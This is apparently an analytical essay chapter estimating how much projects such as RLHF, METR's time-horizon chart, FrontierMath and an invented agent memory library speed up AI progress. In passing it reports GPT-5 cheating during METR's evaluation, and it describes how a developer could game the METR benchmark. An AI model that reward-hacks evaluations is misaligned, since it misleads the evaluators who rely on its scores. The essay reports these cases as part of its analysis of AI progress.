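A product can speed up AI development even if no developer learns anything technical from it, by showing investors and rival companies that people will pay for it. Evidence of this would include customers who had never paid for AI before, companies that change their plans in response, and investors who cite the product when they fund the training of larger models. A large number of users is weaker evidence, because they may have switched from a similar product.

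The main precedent is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training on people's ratings that began as alignment research. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wanted to try the basic solution before harder ones such as amplification. ChatGPT also grew out of WebGPT, the browsing model in the 2023 survey of additions. A member of the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web" to Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021. Ngo also remembers John Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest.

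*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended that research. Christiano thought imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, did nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as it became more useful. Safety researchers were also a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. His "wild" guess was that his own work in those years, including early language-model training, sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

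Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, with an effect comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He credited this mostly to human feedback, which he saw as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that people were reacting to a free and convenient chat window and to two years of progress they had not noticed, and that they would have noticed that progress when GPT-4 came out, at the latest.

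Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared figures. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought each extra dollar would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race much more. He raised his estimate of its impact by half when he learned that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

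The evidence on how much human feedback contributed is mixed. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3 on written demonstrations and highly rated answers, and a later version with human feedback in the full sense. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later version was only modestly better, but OpenAI may have changed other things between them. Ngo points to InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times as large. But, as another researcher told Ngo, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please those same raters. InstructGPT had also learned from written demonstrations, so the improvement wasn't due to human feedback alone.

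Microsoft's Bing chatbot may be a better comparison. It appears not to have had this training at first, and its replies were erratic enough that Habryka considered it commercially unviable. But the claim about its training is an outsider's guess.

Christiano's claim that others would have done the work anyway also seems weaker than it first appears. The only other company working on capabilities that Habryka knew had set up this kind of training was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI, led the work on a similar chatbot. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, recalls that he "thought it wouldn't work" because it seemed too easy. Ngo argues that the "someone else" in this argument was often another researcher who was worried about AI and reasoning in the same way. As with the six attack frameworks, each team can look replaceable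 even if the teams together made a large difference.

Human feedback probably helped make ChatGPT a success, but some other chatbot would probably have had a similar effect within months. A project's investors and customers matter most when it is the first to make an ability usable, and much less when it improves one that people already buy.

The invented library falls in the less worrying group. It is free, but its users pay AI companies for the models that run on it. Suppose 20,000 people each spend $50 a month on jobs they do with the library, or $12 million a year in total. If they would have spent nine-tenths of that on the same jobs with a rival harness, the library brings AI companies $1.2 million a year in new revenue. That is about 8,000 times less than Habryka's figure for ChatGPT and is unlikely to start an arms race.

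### Do the tools speed up AI researchers?

AI companies also use AI to build AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into finding and choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing its code, where AI tools have made the most visible difference. The paper reports that 47% of software developers use AI tools every day and that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic's chief executive says some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. In one experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes outperformed human experts.

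These figures measure how much people use the tools and what the tools can do, but not how much time the tools save. A researcher may generate half her code with AI and spend the time she gains checking that code for mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to run randomised trials, survey their staff and record how researchers spend their hours. They also want to know whether safety teams gain as much as other teams, which existing data doesn't show.

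Randomised trials matter because people judge their own speed badly. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work through 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence of how well they work now. When METR tried to repeat the trial, many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most, so the second trial probably understated the benefit.

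Even a tool that makes coding much faster speeds up research by less, because coding is only part of the work. If a task takes up a fraction *f* of a researcher's time and a tool makes it *s* times as fast, the researcher's overall speed rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). With *f* at 0.4 and *s* at 2, this is 1.25. Even if the tool did the task instantly, the factor would be only 1.67. Experiments also need computing power, so researchers who write code faster may wait longer for free machines. Chan and colleagues nonetheless think some speed-up is plausible, and these limits could loosen as AI takes over more of the other stages of research.

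To find out whether a project helps AI researchers, an assessor should check whether they use it, whether it saves them time in a fair trial, and whether it speeds up a part of their work that holds them back. The invented library lengthened the time horizon on machine-learning experiments by 12%, but time horizon measures which tasks an agent can finish, so researchers won't necessarily work 12% faster.

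Suppose the library saves researchers 5% of their time on jobs that last more than a day, and such jobs make up 40% of their work. Each user then saves 2%. If one AI researcher in fifty uses it, the average saving across the field is 0.04%. The team couldn't confirm that figure directly. A job can easily take twice as long as expected, so even detecting the 5% would take several thousand jobs. It would be easier to find out who uses the library. If one large AI company gave it to all its researchers, that would change the estimate far more than a more precise trial would.

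## When a project only publishes information about AI abilities

Some projects only measure what existing models can do, without producing a tool or method. A research group gives the models a set of tasks, counts how many they complete and publishes the scores. This doesn't make any model more capable, but the scores may change what people build next and how fast they build it. That makes measurement the hardest kind of alignment-neutral project to judge.

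If a project publishes a test of AI abilities, developers may train their models to do well on it and so make faster progress on whatever it measures. Investors may also grow more confident that AI will be profitable. Both effects bring stronger AI sooner. But the public and governments may also learn what is coming early enough to prepare for it or slow it down, which lowers the risk. One publication can have all of these effects or only one. For example, a test with secret tasks is hard to train for but can still impress investors.

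### METR's time horizon chart

The best-known case is METR's chart of the time horizons of leading models, plotted against their release dates. It first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model gets its place on the chart:

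1. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times when they succeed.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the chance of success for each task length.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is logistic and can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and a third of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

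The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, which METR needed because its older set was unreliable above 16 hours.

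The trend is much more certain than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but its horizon was estimated at 59 minutes because it solved none of the six that take two to four hours.

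It is also unclear how well the chart's horizons apply to ordinary work. In a list of the chart's limitations for METR, one of its main authors wrote that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of the chart with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

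METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI. The best models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", but METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So an investor or a minister who assumes that a company can hand a 27-hour job to an AI agent is probably acting on an overestimate.

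### Who has used the chart

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The same article cites a Google DeepMind engineer who thought that many people had first encountered the argument for AI's importance through the benchmark. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that governments use. In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said that the whole tech world sometimes seemed to be waiting for the chart's next update.

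Investors also used METR's measurements. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of Sequoia, one of the best-known venture capital firms, cited them and the seven-month doubling, and wrote that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks. They extended the trend to predict that agents would reliably handle a day's worth of expert work by 2028, a year's worth by 2034 and a century's worth by 2037.

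### The argument that measuring makes it worse

A critic who had written a task for METR's suite argued on LessWrong in 2026 that measuring general abilities is no longer a good way to reduce the risk. The critic regards the Sequoia article as strong evidence that the chart does harm. Venture capitalists tend to follow each other, so a prominent firm's endorsement probably brought in money beyond the firm's own. The critic also found that the most widely read articles citing the chart did not stress safety more than other writing about AI. The *New York Times* reported that enthusiasts and worriers both used the chart to support what they already believed.

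The critic also argues that the information helps AI companies and their investors more than the public. Companies and investors can immediately spend more in response. The public already has a fair idea of what AI can do, because many people use it every day, and has fewer ways to act on a more precise figure. The critic accepts that governments learn from the chart and considers this the best counterargument.

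METR and many journalists compare the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The critic thinks the comparison is more accurate than they intend. Gordon Moore co-founded a chip company, so he was not an outside forecaster, and he later called his law "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Once the industry accepted the rate, each company believed it would fall behind if it moved more slowly, so all of them invested enough to keep up. Carver Mead, who coined the name, said in 1992 that the law was really about human activity and "what you're allowed to believe". If AI companies treat METR's line the same way, the chart partly causes the progress it predicts, even if nobody trains on METR's tasks.

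The chart came out on 19 March 2025, after the release of every model in its first version, so it can't have caused that part of the trend. Horizons have grown faster since then, but this is weak evidence that the chart sped up progress. The 2025 paper had already noted a possible acceleration from 2024, and training on problems with checkable answers is enough to explain it. The chart could still have affected later models, but the Sequoia article doesn't establish that it did, because the firm was already investing in AI and investors will cite whatever chart supports an investment they want to justify.

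### The reply from METR

A METR researcher, speaking only for themselves, had answered a similar worry in another discussion. Somebody had said that long software tasks were about the last thing companies should optimise for, because those tasks combine long periods of independent work with skills useful for building better AI. The researcher replied that AI companies already believe in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, and openly aim for it. The public doesn't believe in it yet, so telling the public what companies already think should change its behaviour more than the companies'.

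The researcher also described what we would see if the chart mainly drew investment into self-improving AI. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better agents. Business customers would choose between models by their time horizons. Roadmaps, leaked or public, would set targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. Moore's law probably sped up the chip industry because companies could plan for the next generation of chips, but the researcher thought it much harder to plan for the next time horizon.

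METR has made several choices that might reduce excitement. It doesn't colour-code models by company or publish a ranking, discusses risks in several parts of the paper, and keeps many tasks private, though mainly to protect the benchmark. It could also publish less often, seek less publicity or build a worse benchmark. The researcher found none of these options appealing at the time but might reconsider.

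An employee of an AI company added that people exaggerate how much companies care about benchmarks. Hundreds of millions of people use the companies' products, and an ordinary user choosing between two of them doesn't know the scores. The employee said the company had reasons to care about long tasks and AI research, but that these were unrelated to METR's benchmark.

This is fairly good evidence about product decisions, but the employee has an interest in the matter and was talking about users, not investors. The METR researcher's list also misses effects on investors. It covers signs that would appear if companies used the chart to guide their decisions, such as asking METR for advice or writing a target into a roadmap. The chart could persuade a pension fund to put 2% more into AI without either of these happening.

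### Observations that would decide the question

Records of investment decisions would be the most direct evidence. If a fund's internal papers show that it planned to invest more after an update to the chart than before, and because of the update, that would support the critic. Share prices might also help, now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, so its figure can come out well after the model does. Economists could compare each published horizon with what forecasters had expected and check whether prices move with the surprise. If they don't, investors probably learn little from the chart.

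Judging how published information affects training requires a different test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that a public document describes the topic of each task, and that many of the tasks between one and four hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs. A company could buy or generate similar problems for training. Because only 14 tasks fall in that range, one or two more successes would noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon. The article does not accuse companies of doing this, because they have their own reasons to work on the same skills.

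To tell these explanations apart, METR could take tasks of equal length, some with published descriptions and some without, and test models from before and after the descriptions came out. If developers are training models to do well on METR's test, later models should improve more on the described tasks. If developers are only pursuing commercially useful skills, models should improve about equally on both sets, as long as both require the same skills.

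The Moore's law analogy also predicts that if growth slows, companies will spend heavily to get back on the trend line because they treat it as a plan. If they accept the slower pace instead, the line was only a description. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 because training on checkable problems would by then take up a large share of computing budgets and could not keep expanding so quickly. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

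The chart has probably encouraged some investment, but nobody has shown that the amount was large. Even with a firm dollar figure, anyone comparing the investment with the chart's benefits would first have to estimate how many months it sped up AI progress by.

### Christiano's case for sharing information

The dispute began before the chart existed. METR started as ARC Evals, a project Christiano helped start, and at first it published little about how it tested agents. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that it should publish much more, including its tasks, its results and even small improvements in agent design where these are hard to separate from the results. He gave two independent reasons.

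One argument for publishing is that understanding what AI can do is valuable in itself. A developer that underestimates its model will spend too little on protecting it from theft, or may assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond mainly to what AI systems can visibly do. Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. He also made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from faster progress. He expected little harm because the people pushing AI forward already know their models well, so published results mostly inform outsiders, and because those people are already short of chips and trained staff.

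The other reason applies only to agents. Christiano thought better agents might be good for safety, or at least neutral. The agents of 2023 worked through steps that people could read, and a better harness would let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. He also worried that neglecting agents for years could create an overhang, where a small investment later produces a sudden jump in ability.

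Christiano roughly estimated that bringing AI forward by one day now through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, because it would use up easy improvements. If a day of preparation is worth twice as much later, when there are more powerful systems to study, that half day is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 of today's days, which makes up for the day lost. But he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. If later progress slows by only 0.2 days, the world loses a day of preparation now and regains the equivalent of 0.4.

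A reader can reject the argument about agents and still accept the one about understanding, as Habryka roughly did. He thought sharing information about AI abilities was good overall, but he expected companies to train agents by rewarding them for finishing whole tasks, which would make the agents hard to check or align.

### How Christiano's forecasts have held up

Habryka was closer to the truth about training. Christiano guessed that training on whole tasks would at most marginally improve performance, but reasoning models have since gained a great deal from it. Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking (cheating to get a high score instead of doing the task). That forecast failed quite early. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) mentions many cases of GPT-5 cheating during its evaluation, and METR's reviewers now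 routinely check for cheating before they publish a horizon.

He was right that the gap between a model's immediate answers and its step-by-step work would widen, as the three-minute estimate for models without chain of thought suggests. But he was relying on the readable steps to make agents safe, and they are a less reliable guide to a model's reasoning than he hoped. His second reason is therefore much weaker than it was in 2023.

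The first has fared better, though some of the evidence people cite for it is weak. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already felt much too low, because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The November figure was 27 hours, which is close to Cotra's first prediction, though it comes from a different set of tasks. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that even specialists underestimate AI than it first seemed.

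AI companies provide better support. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Two months later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the history of his company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. He proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models.

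Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's own curve. He warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance, it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a developer could presumably make its models far more capable while staying within the limit. But companies can't agree on a limit without a shared measure, and this use of measurement could slow AI down, though so far it is only a proposal.

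### Separating results from recipes

Anthropic has also held information back on the grounds that it would speed up other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Naam called this irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep secrets from its rivals, and outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material was dangerous to publish.

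Still, distinguishing conclusions from methods seems useful. A score shows the public how capable a model is. A description of the agent that achieved the score, or of which parts mattered, is more useful to someone building the next agent. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's argument suggested considering what people would try anyway. Cautiously imitating an agent that hobbyists are about to build adds little danger, but a tester who builds a better agent than anyone else would have tried may be doing capability research by accident.

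Suppose the team behind the invented memory and browser library decides not to release it and publishes only its test results. A report that a model's horizon rose from 10 hours to 12 gives developers almost nothing to copy, and the gain is too small to excite an investor. But the team also found that memory accounts for nearly all of the gain outside office work, and developers could use that finding to decide where to put their effort. If the team also publishes the rule the library uses to choose its notes, it will have revealed most of what it meant to withhold. It could instead publish the overall result and share the details only with safety testers who need to check it.

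### FrontierMath, a benchmark built with a developer's money

METR also depends on AI companies. It says the companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, but it withholds many of its tasks from the companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, made a different arrangement for FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems that more than sixty mathematicians helped create. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of it.

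On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on Epoch's benchmark. Epoch revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for supporting the benchmark, which the paper had not mentioned before. In January 2025 a LessWrong user complained that many people who had worked on the problems knew nothing about OpenAI's support. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to 50.

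Six of the mathematicians told Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, that they had not known OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most of them were not sure they would have contributed if they had known.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10% in Epoch's own test. That doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the released model was different from the December one, and OpenAI may have let the earlier model use more computation and tested it on a different selection of problems. Both scores are now long out of date.

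Even if OpenAI kept its word, private access to good problems with known answers would be useful, because a developer can use them to compare two ways of training a model and keep the better one without training on the problems. METR's chart can influence a developer only through information that everyone gets, whereas FrontierMath gave one developer a tool for its own research. A foundation such as Open Philanthropy, which has also paid for benchmarks, has no models to improve with them. A mathematician who worries about faster AI could therefore reasonably write problems for a test funded by such a foundation and refuse to write the same problems for a developer. They can make that choice only if the organisers disclose who is paying and who will see the answers.

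## Estimating how much sooner stronger AI arrives

An arrival shift is how much sooner a project makes AI systems reach a particular level of ability. If they would reach that level at time T₀ without the project and at T₁ with it, the shift is T₀ − T₁. The same project can bring one level forward by a month and another by almost no time. The levels that matter most for catastrophic risk are probably well beyond what current systems can do.

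### Today's lead and the lasting shift

The invented library raised the time horizon from 10 hours to 12, which is log₂(12/10), or about 0.26 of a doubling. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, so people with the library are about 0.95 months of ordinary progress ahead of everyone else.

Errors in the horizons mostly don't affect this figure, because an error that multiplies both by the same amount leaves their ratio unchanged. The doubling time matters more. It changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's checks, which would put the lead between 0.85 and 1.04 months. But Naam finds that horizons on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If horizons double only every seven months, the library's lead is 1.8 months, because a slower field takes longer to catch up with the same improvement.

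The lead may not last, though. Suppose a rival releases equally good memory software three months later. From then on, agents can do the same tasks whether or not the team wrote its library. Getting from a 10-hour horizon to a 1,000-hour one takes 6.6 doublings, or about two years, which is well after the rival's release. The library makes a 12-hour horizon arrive 0.95 months sooner but doesn't change when a 1,000-hour horizon arrives, unless it also changed how much AI research people did in those three months.

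That extra research produces the lasting shift. Let *g* be the fraction by which a project raises the whole field's research output, and *D* the number of months before someone else would have supplied the same thing. The field then does *g* × *D* extra months' worth of research, and later milestones arrive about that much sooner.

| Rise in research output | Months until someone else supplies it | Lasting shift |
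|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0.03 months (about one day) |
| 1% | 12 | 0.12 months (about four days) |
| 10% | 3 | 0.3 months (about nine days) |
| 10% | 12 | 1.2 months (about five weeks) |

The team uses the first row for its library. The 1% figure is deliberately high, to allow for copied methods and new revenue as well as researchers' saved time. That saved time came to only 0.04% across the field, and not all of it turns into progress.

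*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) offers a simple model for the conversion. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods, and finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which implies that they account for between half and two-thirds of progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour. So 1% more labour makes methods improve 0.5% faster and speeds up overall progress by 0.25% to 0.33%. On this model, the time the library saves researchers would bring stronger AI forward by about a quarter of an hour.

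In the same model, the 10% rise in output in the last row of the table would take between a third and nearly a half more research labour, sustained for a year. Few software libraries could have that large an effect.

For comparison, Christiano guessed in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over four years, or a few days (0.003 × 48 months ≈ 0.14 months). He also guessed that this put him among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten. If he is anywhere near right, speeding up AI by even a day would be a lot for a small library.

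Extra money probably has less effect than the formula suggests. In the comments on the same essay, Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more AI investment in a single year would bring advanced AI forward by less than a week. Multiplying those percentages by twelve months gives 7 to 18 days. The difference is plausible because companies need time to turn money into trained staff, and each extra dollar tends to buy less progress than the one before.

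The formula also treats the field as a single team. If only developers who are a year behind use the library, it may help them catch up without changing when the first developer reaches a dangerous level of capability. An assessor who cares about that date should count mainly the effect on the leading companies, though one who worries about misuse of open models may care more about the effect on developers who are behind.

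### Whether an early push compounds

Shah and the Conjecture writers disagreed partly about whether small early gains grow. The writers drew two curves of AI progress, one of which got a small early push and reached lethal AI much sooner. They also gave the example of a discovery that brings in $2 billion of extra investment now. If that investment grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more than $2 billion in ten years.

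The extra investment does grow, but so does the rest. Suppose investment would total $100 billion without the discovery, the discovery adds $2 billion, and both amounts grow by 20% a year. After ten years the $100 billion has become $619 billion and the $2 billion has become $12.4 billion, so the extra is still 2%. Investment growing at that rate takes 1.3 months to increase by 2%, so the discovery puts the field 1.3 months ahead both at the start and ten years later.

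Shah's point, as a formula, is that if ability doubles every *d* months, multiplying it by 1 + ε makes each later level of ability arrive *d* × log₂(1 + ε) months sooner. Critics also noticed that the "small" push on the graph had roughly doubled the field's progress all at once. To bring lethal AI from fifteen years away to ten, a push has to add five years' worth of progress.

The lead is harder to estimate when growth is faster than exponential. Suppose ability takes twelve months to double now but will take only three in a few years. A 2% gain today is a lead of 0.34 months, or about ten days. How this lead changes depends on why growth speeds up.

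If growth speeds up because AI systems do more of the research as they improve, a field that is ten days ahead reaches each faster stage ten days sooner, so its lead stays at ten days. But once ability doubles every three months, ten days of progress raises it by about 8%, four times the original 2% gap. If growth speeds up for outside reasons, such as chip factories that open on fixed dates, the gap in ability stays at 2% and the lead shrinks to less than three days.

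An early push can matter more when growth is faster than exponential. The gap in ability it creates can widen, and a 2% gain made early saves more days than a 2% gain made late. But the push still doesn't bring distant milestones forward by more days than it saved at the start. That would require something outside the process to slow progress later. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace of research in 2028, work that takes a month today would take two months then, so having already done it would save two months.

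### How far AI now speeds up its own development

The main evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, for which its staff spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

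The result surprised many specialists. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

In Cotra's model, doubling the pace of progress takes roughly four to nine times as much research labour. Sustaining that pace takes still more, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Cotra's rough guess is that the multiple is now ten, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for everyone else's one, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

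But a single speed-up doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of additions, now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He has changed his mind less about the other two. Labour has already doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power, which is evidence that such a shortage wouldn't stop acceleration at once, though it could later. He writes that whether full automation would lead to ever faster progress "still could go either way".

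The difficulty of doing research in parallel may also limit progress (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery, so extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different tasks and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. A factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it brings in, because they have to find, build and test each improvement. Computers can run many experiments at once, but a training run includes calculations that each need the previous one's result.

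Trammell calls anything that raises this limit "parallelization technology." If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual models hold and progress can explode. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but more slowly. If it improves only enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research.

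The observed acceleration may also be smaller or less general than it looks. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The index also covers well-specified tasks, not work such as choosing a new research direction. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

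Faster-than-exponential progress now seems more likely than steady exponential progress for the next year or so, at least inside the leading companies. Since AI seems to cause most of the acceleration, an assessor should expect most of a lead, measured in days, to last. Whether progress will keep speeding up beyond the next year or so is much less certain.

This adds little to the estimate for the invented library. A one-day gain remains about one day, and a rival may catch up in less than three months because its programmers have better AI too. If they need only six weeks, the lasting shift falls to half a day.

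Trammell's argument does show one way the team could be underestimating its library. Trammell gives Anthropic's tools for coordinating teams of agents as an example of parallelization technology. Shared memory might also help agents work in parallel, by stopping them from repeating each other's failed experiments. If so, the library could help a thousand agents far more than it helps one. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. The team could run this test with and without its library to see whether the library raises the number of agents that can work together before adding more stops helping.

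### If someone else would have done it anyway

*D* depends partly on whether the project is replaceable, meaning that someone else would soon have done the same thing. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats replaceability as a dangerous excuse. It argues that few researchers work at the cutting edge of AI, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may go unused for years.

Another of Christiano's critics argued that if others would have developed human feedback anyway, his work on it can't have done any good either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a great deal, and that most work in science and engineering has mainly this kind of effect. Replaceability makes a project's good and bad effects temporary, but doesn't eliminate them.

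The team should also use the average value of *D* instead of the most likely one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a rival releases similar software in three months and a 10% chance that nobody does so for five years. The average delay is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60, or 8.7 months, nearly three times the most likely value. A 1% rise in output then gives a lasting shift of more than two and a half days. The team can estimate the unlikely case from how long others took to match earlier libraries of the same kind.

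The estimate also depends on what the would-be rival does instead. If they had planned the same software and now drop it, they have three months free. They may spend that time on something unrelated to AI, or on another tool that nobody had planned to build. If they build another tool, the field ends up with an extra one, and part of the acceleration lasts even though the original library was replaceable.

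Another check is whether everybody's estimates could be true at once. Christiano objected to Habryka's $10 billion estimate for ChatGPT partly because many other things had affected AI investment on a similar scale, including Google's decisions about language models, Microsoft's willingness to fund OpenAI and the surprising success of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If each is credited with a large share of the investment, the shares soon add up to more than 100%.

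He later added, in Habryka's favour, that independent influences partly cancel out, so their squares add up rather than the influences themselves. A hundred events that each raise or lower investment by $10 billion produce a typical total swing of only $100 billion, because √100 × 10 is 100. This means that many events can each have a large effect without the total becoming absurd. The argument doesn't apply to events that aren't independent, such as ten libraries all made in response to the same success by a competitor.

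### When drawing out hidden ability early softens a later jump

The library may also reduce an overhang, because existing models could already do longer jobs if someone gave them better memory. If nobody supplies that memory until the horizon has reached 100 hours, the horizon would jump to 120 hours almost at once, and people would have no time to get used to the systems in between. Supplying it earlier spreads the change over a longer period.

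Christiano applied similar reasoning to money in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He would rather transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because companies that have held back on spending can still increase it very quickly once they see what AI can do.

For a smaller jump later to offset the cost of an early push, several things have to be true:

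1. Someone would almost certainly have drawn out the ability before AI became dangerous.
2. Doing it early doesn't attract money, people or ideas that take the field further.
3. The missing piece isn't the last thing standing between current systems and dangerous ones.
4. Enough time remains for the later slowdown to happen.

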